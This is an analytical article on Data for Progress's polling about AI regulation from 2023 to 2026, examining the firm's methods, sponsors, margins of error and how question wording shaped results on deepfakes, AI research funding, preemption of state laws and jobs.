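# Data for Progress polling on AI regulation and AI risk

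## What Data for Progress is and how it polls

Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm and think tank based in Washington, DC. It surveys American voters about policy, publishes the results for free, and advises campaigns and advocacy groups. It first asked about artificial intelligence (AI) in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its later questions have followed current political debates, from deepfakes and federal research money in 2024 to state AI laws, jobs and data centers in 2025 and 2026.

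Data for Progress is easy to confuse with Demand Progress, a separate advocacy group whose AI polls come from another firm, Tavern Research. The two sometimes work together. Data for Progress' newsletter *pollin' 9 to 5* (2026) reports a joint poll on US military ties with Israel.

### Founders, leaders and money

The activist Sean McElwee, the computational scientist Colin McAuliffe and the political scientist Jon Green founded Data for Progress in 2018. Their aim was political from the start. On an early fundraising page, the organisation wrote that hardly anyone polled left-wing ideas such as ending cash bail, and argued, "When left issues aren't polled, they aren't on the agenda." The *Data for Progress* profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, says the group "measures — and moves — public opinion". After the November 2026 midterms, its newsletter *blue? for november? groundbreaking!*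 (2026) celebrated the Democratic victory and credited economic populism for it.

McElwee lost his post at the end of 2022, and accounts of the reason differ. The New Republic's *Who Is Sean McElwee, the Progressive Buddy of Sam Bankman-Fried?* attributes his departure to an allegation that he bet on elections, which raised the question of whether he might skew polls to suit his bets. The American Prospect (2023), citing New York magazine, attributes it to an allegation that he pressed an employee to make political donations and promised repayment, which he and the employee have long denied. *Sean McElwee’s Betting Against Democracy* (Heer, 2023), a hostile column in The Nation, describes a staff revolt with several causes, including the betting. The betting is the more serious issue for anyone reading the polls. Heer calls manipulation a "worrying possibility" but identifies no poll whose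 numbers McElwee changed.

Data for Progress conducted all of its AI polls after he left. Danielle Deiseroth, previously a climate analyst at the group, became interim director, according to InfluenceWatch. Ryan O'Donnell, a survey methodologist who had worked on the group's election polls since 2019, now runs it. Data for Progress announced his appointment in October 2025.

Data for Progress has several sources of funding. When it advertised the director's job in 2025, the duties included maintaining relationships with major donors and philanthropic networks. The group also sells polling to campaigns and advocacy organisations, and it asks the public for small monthly gifts on its donation page, *Go monthly for DFP*. It began as a project of Tides Advocacy and now has its own company, Data for Progress, Inc. Both are 501(c)(4) organisations, a US tax category for nonprofits that may lobby.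 The law does not require such groups to publish their donors' names, so unless Data for Progress discloses them, an outsider cannot tell whether a funder has a stake in AI policy.

### How a poll is made

In a typical AI poll, Data for Progress surveyed 1,225 likely voters nationwide on June 26 and 27, 2024. Likely voters are people a pollster expects to vote in the next election. Data for Progress ran the survey in English using a web panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for a small reward.

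Before the 2022 midterms, Johannes Fischer, then the group's lead survey methodologist, explained its recruiting in *How We're Thinking About Polling the Midterms*. For some election polls, the group draws names from a commercial voter file and contacts people by text, phone or mail. For web surveys, it gets respondents from several online marketplaces. It sets quotas to keep any one kind of person from dominating the sample, and asks screening questions to catch professional survey-takers and people who lie about themselves. Software then flags respondents who rush or pay no attention, and the group discards their answers or gives them less weight.

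Data for Progress then weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the electorate. In June 2024 it weighted by age, gender, education, race, geography and recalled 2020 vote. It used raking, which adjusts one trait at a time. Suppose 700 of the 1,225 respondents had been women, when the target was 653 (the weighted figure in the published results). Each woman would then count as 653/700, or 0.93 of a person, and each man as 572/525, or 1.09. Correcting for education would slightly upset the gender balance again, so the software cycles through the traits until all of them match. Fischer adds that the weights stay as close to equal as possible and within upper and lower limits, which keeps any one respondent from dominating.

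The weighting targets come from the voter file, census data and a statistical model of turnout, so "likely voters" is partly a product of the weighting. *The Tech Behind Data for Progress*, by the group's engineers Katz-Brown, Thomas and colleagues, mentions that the software also automatically computes a second set of weights, so the same interviews can represent all American adults.

The published file contains toplines, which are the results for all respondents, and crosstabs, which split those results by party, sex, age and other groups. Party is self-reported, not taken from registration forms, and is not used in weighting. Data for Progress leaves subgroups with fewer than 50 people out of the crosstabs but still counts those people in the total, so the June 2024 crosstabs have columns for Black, white and Latino voters but none for Asian Americans. Data for Progress (2025) attached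 an almost identical method note to an August 2025 survey of 1,257 likely voters.

Three more terms recur in these polls. An informed question is asked after respondents read a description or an argument. A forced-choice question has respondents pick between stated positions instead of saying whether they support or oppose one. Net support is the percentage who support a proposal minus the percentage who oppose it, so 55 percent for and 35 percent against gives +20.

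### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/n)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, from a result of 50 percent, where chance has the most room to move the figure. The 1.96 sets the range wide enough to cover the true value in 95 of 100 such samples. For the full June 2024 sample, √(0.25/1,225) is 0.0143, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, or 2.8 points. The method note rounds this to ±3. For the 295 independents the same sum gives 5.7 points, twice as much. (The 295 is itself a weighted count. The file does not include the number of independents who actually answered.)

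Net support has a larger margin of error than either percentage used to calculate it, because a voter who switches sides changes both percentages. In the example above, net support of +20 in a sample of 1,225 has a margin of error of about 5.2 points.

Weighting widens all of these margins. If a few respondents have large weights, the result depends heavily on who they happened to be, so it is only as precise as a result from a smaller sample. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which equals the average of the squared weights when the weights average 1. If half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and half had 1.5, the design effect would be 1.25, and 1,225 interviews would give the same precision as 980 unweighted ones (1,225 / 1.25).

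Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026) had 1,591 respondents and a simple margin of error of 2.5 points. Its design effect of 1.45 cut the effective sample to 1,097 and raised the margin to 2.96 points. The increase was larger in the January omnibus survey by AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling. That survey had 1,144 respondents and a design effect of 1.81, which raised its margin from 2.9 points to 3.9.

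Data for Progress records a design effect for every set of weights, according to Katz-Brown and colleagues, but its June 2024 note includes only the margin of error "associated with the sample size". The right-hand column below uses Wave's design effect of 1.45 to show roughly how much error that margin leaves out. The true figure for each group could be higher or lower.

| Group, June 2024 | Weighted number | Simple margin (points) | Margin with a design effect of 1.45 |
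|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 1,225 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Democrats | 487 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Republicans | 443 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Independents and third party | 295 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Latino voters | 146 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| Black voters | 133 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

A gap of six or seven points between Democrats and independents in a single poll may therefore be nothing but noise.

The margin-of-error formula is valid when participants are selected at random, but people in an opt-in web panel chose to join, and a design effect doesn't correct for that. Some firms therefore refuse to print a margin. Researchscape, for example, states that a theoretical sampling margin is "not applicable" to its online samples. ABC News requires random sampling in all or nearly all of the polls it uses. Data for Progress follows the more common practice of printing a margin anyway, which is best read as the minimum error.

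The choice of panel matters more for some questions than for others. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits a pollster weights by, and in opinions that go along with those traits. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Research Highlight* (2025) warns that weighting may fail when people's chance of answering depends on what the survey measures. This could affect polls on AI. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and past vote, their views on AI will differ too, and weighting by the six traits would not correct for that. Nobody has shown that this happens in the Data for Progress polls, or in which direction it would shift the results.

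### Its record against election results

Only elections let us check a pollster's numbers against an official count. On its *Our Mission* page, Data for Progress says it was among the most accurate pollsters of 2020 and the most accurate in the 2021 New York City mayoral primary. Heer is much less impressed. Using records from FiveThirtyEight, a site that graded pollsters, he finds that in 2020 the group overestimated support for Democrats in five Senate races and in the presidential contest in four states. In 2022 it erred in the other direction, and its polls pointed to a Republican wave that didn't happen.

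These accounts can be reconciled, because most pollsters overestimated support for Democrats in 2020, and a firm could do the same and still beat its peers. Data for Progress has also missed in opposite directions, which is evidence against a fixed partisan tilt, although Heer suspects that the 2022 numbers served McElwee's centrist politics.

Its polls of primary elections have varied in accuracy. Jacobin's *How Sean McElwee’s “Normie-Progressive Theory of Change” Doomed Samelys López* (2020) blames one "extremely wrong" poll for a socialist candidate's defeat in a twelve-way Bronx race. In a neighbouring district the same year, Data for Progress was the only public pollster to show Jamaal Bowman ahead of the incumbent, Eliot Engel, and Bowman won.

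FiveThirtyEight graded the group a B when Heer wrote in May 2023. Other figures come second-hand, from notes that users of the social network X attached to posts. One, in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), gives an average bias of 1.5 points toward Democrats and 78 percent of races called correctly. Another, from July 2024, ranks the group 24th. FiveThirtyEight rated 540 pollsters that year, according to Morris's *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538*. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Data for Progress* page reports 2.7 stars, presumably on FiveThirtyEight's three-star scale. That would be a good score, but *What are the best pollsters in America?* explains that the stars rewarded openness as well as accuracy, so a firm earned points for such things as publishing its question wording. All these figures are more than two years old, and Nate Silver's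 Silver Bulletin has since taken over the ratings.

Even a perfect score on election polls would be little evidence that the AI polls are accurate. The FiveThirtyEight data set compares each poll's figures for two candidates with the votes they received, but there is no vote count to check a question about whether Congress should regulate AI. Answers to such a question also depend on its wording in a way that a choice between two named candidates does not. In the June 2024 poll, support for one proposal fell by nine points after the same respondents, with the same weights, read about industry lobbying. The election record is evidence that the group can assemble a reasonable cross-section of partisans. It is weaker evidence of accuracy on a subject where the parties barely differ, since weighting by past vote does little to correct an error that Democrats and Republicans share.

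### Sponsors and what gets published

Data for Progress conducts many of its polls with a partner, typically an advocacy group with a position on the subject. *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2024 post by Fairclough and Blank, covers one survey conducted with Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, and another that Data for Progress conducted alone. The post credits Accountable Tech but does not state who paid or who drafted the questions.

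A release usually consists of a post with charts, plus toplines and crosstabs with the wording of each question. The detailed file may be on the partner's website, as the June 2024 one is at Accountable Tech. That file does not include unweighted counts, a design effect, the names of panel suppliers, or Accountable Tech's name. Each page has a six-character code, FT9Y9H, which staff can enter into an internal system, closed to outsiders, to find the survey, the weights and the person who ran the report.

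The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, has a stricter disclosure list. Its *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) calls for the sponsor, the original funder if different, the exact wording, and any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers.

The obvious objection to sponsored polling is that the sponsor chooses the questions. A group that wants AI regulation can pick the proposal, describe it in its supporters' terms, and mention a damaging fact about the industry just before asking for an opinion. The usual reply is that the wording is public, so readers can discount a loaded question. Chris Skovron of the polling company Civiqs made a broader defence in an early profile of the group in the Columbia Journalism Review: "They have an agenda, but what they are doing is methodologically sound." Civiqs was a partner of Data for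 Progress, so his view was not a neutral one, but his two claims are compatible. Putting a slanted question to a careful sample still gives a fair measure of how voters respond to that slant.

The reply works less well against selective release. Staff choose which questions go into each published report, and Katz-Brown and colleagues write that a report can go through "many iterations by our staff and partners". The questions in the June 2024 file are numbered 1 to 4, but that doesn't prove that respondents were asked nothing else or that every result was published. ABC News requires the full questionnaire and complete results before it will use a poll. Readers of a Data for Progress release see only the questions that the group and its partner decided to publish.

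## 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT, deepfakes and federal AI funding

### March 2023: a product most voters had not heard of

When Data for Progress first asked about AI, 55 percent of likely voters had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT, and 10 percent had heard "a lot". Among voters without a college degree, 63 percent had heard nothing. Most voters under 45 had heard at least a little. Kacholia published these results in May 2023 in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*. The survey dates from March 24, 2023, and had 1,194 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running catalogue of polls.

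Other pollsters found the public somewhat better informed that month. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023), 18 percent of 10,701 adults had heard a lot about ChatGPT. In Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023), 62 percent had little or no knowledge of it, while more than a third knew a fair amount. Data for Progress found less familiarity than Pew, which recruits its panel by random sampling. This is mild evidence against the worry that web panels attract people who are unusually keen on technology, though likely voters are older than adults in general, which would explain part of the gap. By February 2025, only 19 percent of registered voters had never heard of ChatGPT, according to the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

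Respondents answered almost all the other questions in the March 2023 poll after reading background information. After reading what ChatGPT can do and how it might affect various industries, 47 percent said they were concerned about its effect on their own lives, 19 percent were indifferent and 16 percent were scared. Concern was higher among voters over 65 (55 percent) than among those aged 18 to 34 (32 percent).

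Four policy questions followed. Kacholia and AI Impacts between them give the results and describe what respondents read before answering:

| Proposal | What respondents read | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down AI progress | A message on each side | 56 | 35 | +21 |
| "Creating a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI" | A neutral description | 62 | 27 | +35 |
| Make companies disclose their training data | A description favouring disclosure | 79 | 11 | +68 |
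| Antitrust action against big technology companies | A message on each side | 66 | 23 | +43 |

The message for slowing down included the drawback that the US might give up short-term growth and international competitiveness. Representative Ted Lieu had suggested the agency in the New York Times in January. Training data is the text and images a model learns from, and OpenAI had declined to describe what it used for GPT-4. The antitrust question included information about who owns models like ChatGPT.

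An Ipsos poll a month later backs up the largest majority, which would otherwise be suspect because it came from the only question with a one-sided description. Ipsos asked about requiring companies to disclose data sources, training processes and decision-making methods, and AI Impacts records 77 percent in support and 12 percent opposed.

### Opinions formed during the survey

More than half of these voters had said earlier in the survey that they had heard nothing about ChatGPT, yet only about one in ten withheld an opinion on any of the four proposals. It is unclear what the other voters' answers reflected.

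The answers partly reflected voters' general politics. Democrats backed the federal agency by 63 points and Republicans by 18, much the split one would expect over any new regulator. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support slowing AI down (58 percent to 52 percent), which does not obviously require a bigger government. Voters who have never heard of ChatGPT can still have views on Washington, Google and machines that replace workers. AI itself was not new to them either. In a 2017 Morning Consult survey in the AI Impacts catalogue, 71 percent agreed that there should be national regulations on AI, and 14 percent disagreed.

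Much of the rest was probably weakly held. The agency is a good test because five pollsters asked about something like it between January and July 2023. Support ranged from 50 to 70 percent, while opposition varied proportionally more, from 14 to 41 percent. The 14 percent comes from a YouGov poll in which 30 percent were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Data for Progress found 27 percent opposed and only 11 percent without an opinion. Some of those opponents might have said they didn't know if they had been given a little more encouragement to do so.

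AI also mattered little to voters at the time. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that under 1 percent considered it the most important political issue.

Informed questions are still useful because most people learn about a bill from someone's description of it, and legislators have good reason to want to know how they will react. But in a real political fight, opponents describe the bill too. A 62 percent result after a neutral paragraph is therefore better evidence of lasting support than 79 percent after a favorable one, unless other polls support the higher figure, as Ipsos's polling did here.

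### 56 percent or 72 percent for slowing down

In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank that advocates a cautious approach to AI, announced that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 voters for AIPI in July. The result looks like a 16-point swing from the 56 percent in March.

Data for Progress's question, however, included a downside to slowing down, while AIPI's did not. AIPI's respondents chose between "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and developing and deploying it "more quickly". They had no option to keep the current pace, so anyone who preferred that had to pick a direction or decline to answer.

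Other surveys show how much the options matter. Public First polled in the same month as Data for Progress and let people choose the current pace, which was the most popular answer. The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey offered "fine" as an answer, and 49 percent thought development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. An AIPI survey let respondents choose only "faster" or "slower". It was fielded on May 3, evidently in 2024, since it came after the institute's first poll and used 2020 election results for weighting.

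| Survey | Choices | Slower (%) | Other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Accelerate, slow, same pace | 33 | 39 same pace, 11 accelerate |
| AIMS, 2023 | Too fast, fine, too slow | 49 | 30 fine, 2.5 too slow, 19 uncertain |
| Data for Progress, March 2023 | Slow down at a cost, or don't | 56 | 35 against slowing |
| AIPI, July 2023 | Slow down, or go more quickly | 72 | 12 more quickly |
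| AIPI, May 2024 | Slower or faster | 83 | 17 faster |

In the May 2024 survey, only 50 percent of the same respondents agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 33 percent disagreed. At least a third of the sample therefore chose "slower" without endorsing a significant slowdown.

A smaller discrepancy concerns AIPI's first poll. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* pairs the 72 percent with "just 8%" who wanted to speed up. AI Impacts lists 12 percent for that question and attributes the 8 percent to another, in which 82 percent chose to "go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* also pairs the 8 percent with the 82 percent. The press release probably combined figures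 from two questions.

Opinion may also have shifted a little, but YouGov's trend shows no sign of growing alarm that spring. In January, 36 percent thought AI text generation was bad for society, and in May 34 percent did. The difference in wording is large enough to account for the whole gap.

The lower figure is therefore the more informative of the two, because a majority still chose to slow down after reading that doing so might reduce growth and competitiveness, including most Democrats, independents and Republicans. The sentiment has lasted. In March 2026, Ipsos found that 66 percent agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group.

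### Early 2024: deepfakes and Biden's order

By the next round of polling, politicians had turned their attention to deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that show a person saying or doing something they didn't. Sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had spread across X in January 2024, and a presidential election was coming in November.

Data for Progress ran two surveys within a week. It conducted the first alone, polling 1,231 likely voters on January 31 and February 1, and the second with Accountable Tech, polling 1,225 from February 2 to 5. *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a slide deck by the communications firm Seven Letter, reproduces several of the questions with their dates and full answers.

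In the Accountable Tech survey, respondents read a definition of deepfakes and then rated their concern about fakes of candidates in the coming election. The headline figure of 80 percent combines 47 percent who were very concerned with 33 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 15 percent were "only a little concerned". When asked about labels, 83 percent chose the statement that companies should have to label AI-generated content "used to influence an election", and 10 percent chose the statement that they should not. This question also forced a choice, but it was fair because the two statements differed only by the word "not".

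In the January survey, at least 80 percent each of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported state bills that would make creators disclose when such media is fake, for instance with a watermark. At least 85 percent of each group supported the DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would let people sue over sexually explicit AI-generated images of themselves made without their consent.

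Majorities this large rarely come from wording alone, and other pollsters found them too. In an August 2024 YouGov survey for Tech Policy Press, which Public Citizen cites, 87 percent supported disclosure of generative AI in political ads. The lowest comparable figure is 64 percent, in AIPI's *New Poll* from June 2024, for a rule requiring broadcasters to disclose it. About a quarter of respondents to that poll were unsure, so few could have opposed the rule.

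The questions on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI produced smaller majorities:

| Action | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for AI in critical government sectors | 73 | 15 |
| A national research database for AI data, software and models | 68 | 16 |
| More AI professionals and data scientists in the federal government | 57 | 28 |

The introduction to this question credited the actions to "the Biden administration", so respondents were also judging Biden. Fairclough and Blank list support in all three party groups elsewhere in their post, but for these actions they mention only "majorities of Independents". Republican support presumably fell short of a majority on at least one of them. The weakest result is for hiring federal staff, which voters have opinions about apart from AI.

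In the January survey, only 11 percent of voters thought they could tell whether AI had generated an image, video or audio clip, while 50 percent answered "it depends" and 30 percent answered no. This question appears in the Seven Letter deck but not in Fairclough and Blank's post. The omission looks harmless, since the result would have strengthened the case for labels, but it shows that a post can leave out questions from the survey it describes.

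Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* concludes that the worst predictions for the 2024 election did not come true, but cautions that there is too little data to say what effect AI had. A poll of voters' fears is not a forecast, and the case for labelling does not depend on the 2024 election having gone badly.

### June 2024: the $32 billion question

On May 15, 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, released a 30-page roadmap for AI policy. It recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research, spread across the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), a law firm's summary, quotes the request for emergency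 money to "fill the gap" between current spending and that target, so the new money would have been less than $32 billion. Jalonick (2024), in the Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, described the $32 billion as covering three years rather than one.

Six weeks later, Data for Progress and Accountable Tech asked 1,225 likely voters about the proposal. In the first question, they described it as "nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money" for AI research and development in the US. They did not tell respondents over what period Congress would spend the money, which agencies would receive it, or how much of it respondents were already paying.

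Thirty-four percent supported the proposal and 60 percent opposed it, for net support of −26. Thirty percent strongly opposed it, while 7 percent strongly supported it. Majorities of Democrats (54 percent), independents (63 percent) and Republicans (66 percent) opposed it.

Earlier that month, AIPI asked 1,481 voters about the same roadmap and got the opposite answer. The Politico newsletter *Voters like the Senate’s AI ‘road map,’ with an asterisk* (Robertson, 2024) reports that 45 percent supported federal money for AI research that would "keep the U.S. ahead on AI". Nineteen percent opposed it and about a third were unsure, for net support of +26.

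A 52-point difference in net support is far beyond sampling error. Two polls from 2023 in the AI Impacts catalogue fall on either side of zero as well:

| Poll | Description of the spending | Support | Oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, April 2023 | "Funding research into AI and its uses" | 62 | 23 | +39 |
| AIPI, June 2024 | Federal funding to keep the US ahead | 45 | 19 | +26 |
| Public First, March 2023 | "Increasing government funding of AI research" | 31 | 41 | −10 |
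| Data for Progress, June 2024 | Nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money | 34 | 60 | −26 |

AIPI's respondents read about a benefit of the funding, while Data for Progress's read about what it would cost them. Neither sponsor had an obvious motive to make research funding look popular, since both want tighter rules on AI, which makes AIPI's result more striking. Still, people seem to like the idea less when they have to weigh it against other priorities. When AIPI had voters rank the roadmap's priorities, only 30 percent favoured research funding, compared with 67 percent for keeping AI away from adversaries.

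Dislike of AI only partly explains the 60 percent. Fairclough (2024) reports in *Likely Voters Are Split on Their Approval of Big Tech Companies* that voters in another poll with Accountable Tech split almost evenly, 46 percent to 45, on big technology companies investing their own resources in AI features.

### A forced choice with an option missing

The second question in the June survey repeated the description and added an argument from "other advocates" that taxpayer money should go to "AI companies, like Amazon and Google" only after Congress requires safety guidelines and third-party testing. Respondents then chose which of two statements was closer to their view. Seventy-three percent chose no funding until such laws pass, 18 percent chose funding regardless, and 9 percent didn't know.

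Respondents read no argument for funding research now. They also read for the first time that the money might go to Amazon and Google, although the roadmap called for it to go through public agencies.

The bigger problem is that voters who never wanted federal money to go to AI had no statement to pick. The nearest was "not until they pass laws". There could have been many such voters. Sixty percent had opposed the spending a moment earlier and only 40 percent had not, so at least 33 of the 73 points for that statement must have come from opponents, and as many as 60 could have. Some of those opponents may have wanted safety laws first, and others may have objected to the expense. A third statement, that Congress should not fund AI research even with safety laws in place, would have separated the two groups.

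Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024) overstates the result. It says the question asked whether voters "agree with the statement" that funding should wait, and reports that 73 percent agreed. But voters were choosing between two statements, and they could pick the one they objected to less without agreeing with it.

### The lobbying question

Next, respondents read that big technology firms had spent $64 million lobbying members of Congress, "including Senator Chuck Schumer", before the proposal came out, and answered the original question again. Support fell to 25 percent and opposition rose to 68 percent, which took net support from −26 to −43.

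The shift was uneven, as the crosstabs from Data for Progress show:

| Group | Net support before | Net support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | −26 | −43 | −17 |
| Democrats | −16 | −28 | −12 |
| Independents and third party | −32 | −52 | −20 |
| Republicans | −36 | −52 | −16 |
| Men | −10 | −37 | −27 |
| Women | −40 | −46 | −6 |

Most of the shift came from men. At the start, 43 percent of men were in support, compared with 26 percent of women, so men had more support to lose.

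The poll's design makes it impossible to tell how much of the 17-point drop in support was due to news of the lobbying. By the time respondents answered again, they had also read the case for safety laws and seen Amazon and Google named as recipients, and most had chosen a statement against immediate funding. Any of these could have lowered support on its own. The repeated question also began "Having read more", which could have prompted some respondents to change their answer.

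Data for Progress could have avoided this by randomly splitting the sample in two, showing one half the proposal alone and the other half the proposal plus the lobbying figure, and comparing the answers. With about 612 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference in net support would have been about 10 points, or 12 with a design effect of 1.45, so an effect of 17 points would have been detectable.

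Because the same people answered both times, the change cannot be due to a different mix of people in each sample. These voters became less favourable over the course of three questions, but the poll can't show which part of the material moved them.

In the final question, 60 percent said that knowing about companies' lobbying lowers their trust in legislation affecting those companies' industry, while 8 percent said it increases their trust. This is weak support for the lobbying explanation, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and the question named Schumer again.

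Majorities in both parties opposed spending a large sum of taxpayer money on AI research. This is the most reliable result, because respondents answered this question first, before reading any arguments. Thirty-four percent supported the spending, but in the forced choice only 18 percent would fund it regardless of safety laws. Nearly half of the supporters, at least 16 of the 34 points, therefore did not choose unconditional funding once the question raised a condition.

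## 2025 and 2026: state AI laws, jobs and data centers

### State laws and preemption

In 2025 the argument in Congress shifted from how much to spend on AI to who should make the rules for it. Thirty-eight states adopted around 100 AI measures that year, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats. The technology industry's allies wanted preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed that autumn. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

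An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute returned to Congress in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes it, says it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The House also passed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill with its own preemption language.

Data for Progress does not appear to have published a question on preemption. Echelon Insights ran the May 2025 survey of likely voters on the ten-year moratorium. A November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters is easier to misattribute to Data for Progress because Demand Progress released it, but Tavern Research conducted it, according to Common Dreams. Demand Progress reports that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents in that poll wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill. Bullfinch Group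 ran the AI poll that Demand Progress released in September 2025. Data for Progress did conduct an AI poll for Demand Progress in March 2026, on military and surveillance access.

Other pollsters' results on state laws appear to conflict. Echelon found that 59 percent opposed the ten-year ban, with Republicans against it by 50 to 31, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. In the same survey, 53 percent trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI, and Public Citizen reports a margin of more than three to one for states over the federal government. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 adults from early 2026, 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead and 15 percent wanted the states to.

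Differences between the questions explain much of the conflict. Echelon found that 73 percent wanted both the state and federal governments to regulate AI. Someone with that view can oppose a ban on state laws and still want the federal government to lead. If the three-to-one margin comes from the same question, it describes at most the other 27 percent. "Politicians in Congress" is also an unflattering way to describe the federal government. A third of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure who should lead.

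The evidence that voters oppose preemption itself is stronger. YouGov found 57 percent against putting it in the defense bill and 19 percent in favor, and even Trump voters opposed it by 43 to 25. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, the Institute for Family Studies' report on that poll, found the same three-to-one margin against the moratorium in June. There is much less evidence that voters want the states to regulate AI. A December 2025 Fox News poll found broad support for developing AI carefully but little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025).

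### The economy and jobs

In February 2026, 46 percent of voters told Data for Progress that AI would probably hurt the economy, and 28 percent said it would help. Voters had been almost evenly split in December 2025, 37 percent to 36 percent, based on the changes reported in Public Citizen's compilation.

The compilation does not include sample sizes, but Data for Progress usually interviews about 1,200 people. For two samples of that size, the margin of error on the rise from 37 to 46 percent is:

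1.96 × √((0.37 × 0.63 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 1,200) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

A design effect of 1.45 in both polls would raise the margin of error to 4.7 points. The eight-point fall has a margin of 3.7 points, or 4.5 with the same design effect. Sampling error can't plausibly explain either change unless the design effect exceeds 4. Changes in question wording, question order or the mix of panel suppliers could still have produced part of the shift.

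Other polls from early 2026 support the February level:

| Poll | Hurt or negative (%) | Help or positive (%) | Other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, December 2025 | 37 | 36 | 27 |
| Data for Progress, February 2026 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| Economist/YouGov, February 2026 | 45 | 17 | 24 equally both, 14 other |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 38 | 19 | 26 equal, 17 not sure |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 42 | 27 | 31 |

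The YouGov figures come from *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026), and the Fox News figures come from *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026). Pessimists outnumber optimists in all four polls from 2026. YouGov and Annenberg let people answer that the effects would balance out, which probably explains their lower figures for optimism. Only Data for Progress has a December figure, so the other three polls cannot confirm the jump.

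Voters are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about its effect on the economy as a whole. In a March 2026 poll by Data for Progress and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, 57 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 51 percent expected job losses in their own community. In a Fox News poll, 56 percent thought AI hurt job creation and 21 percent thought it helped. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Public Citizen cites, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

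Data for Progress has asked further questions about the use of AI to set an individual's pay or prices from personal data. In Colorado in April 2026, 78 percent of likely voters supported a ban on the practice and 20 percent opposed one, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Colorado Voters Overwhelmingly Support Banning Surveillance-Based Pricing and Wages* (2026). Nearly three quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice, yet only 2 percent had no opinion on the ban. As with ChatGPT in 2023, most people formed their view from the pollster's description.

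The national figures are similar. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports 76 percent support for ending data-based pricing, from another joint poll with Data for Progress. Forward Kentucky's *Voters support a progressive agenda focused on lowering costs* lists 70 percent support for a ban that also covers wages. Data for Progress probably conducted that poll too, since the wording closely matches its other work.

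The ban on AI-set prices and wages also did well among swing voters. Between May 15 and June 21, 2026, Data for Progress surveyed 447 of them, a group it puts at about 8 percent of likely voters, and asked them to choose up to three policies that would make them definitely vote for a Democrat. According to Common Dreams, higher taxes on the wealthy came first (28 percent), Medicare for All second (24 percent) and the ban third. The New Republic's *Swing Voters Want Progressive Populism* summarises the third choice as "regulating AI", which is too broad, because a voter could pick the ban out of anger about prices and have no view on any other AI rule. In a sample this small, a result of 24 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

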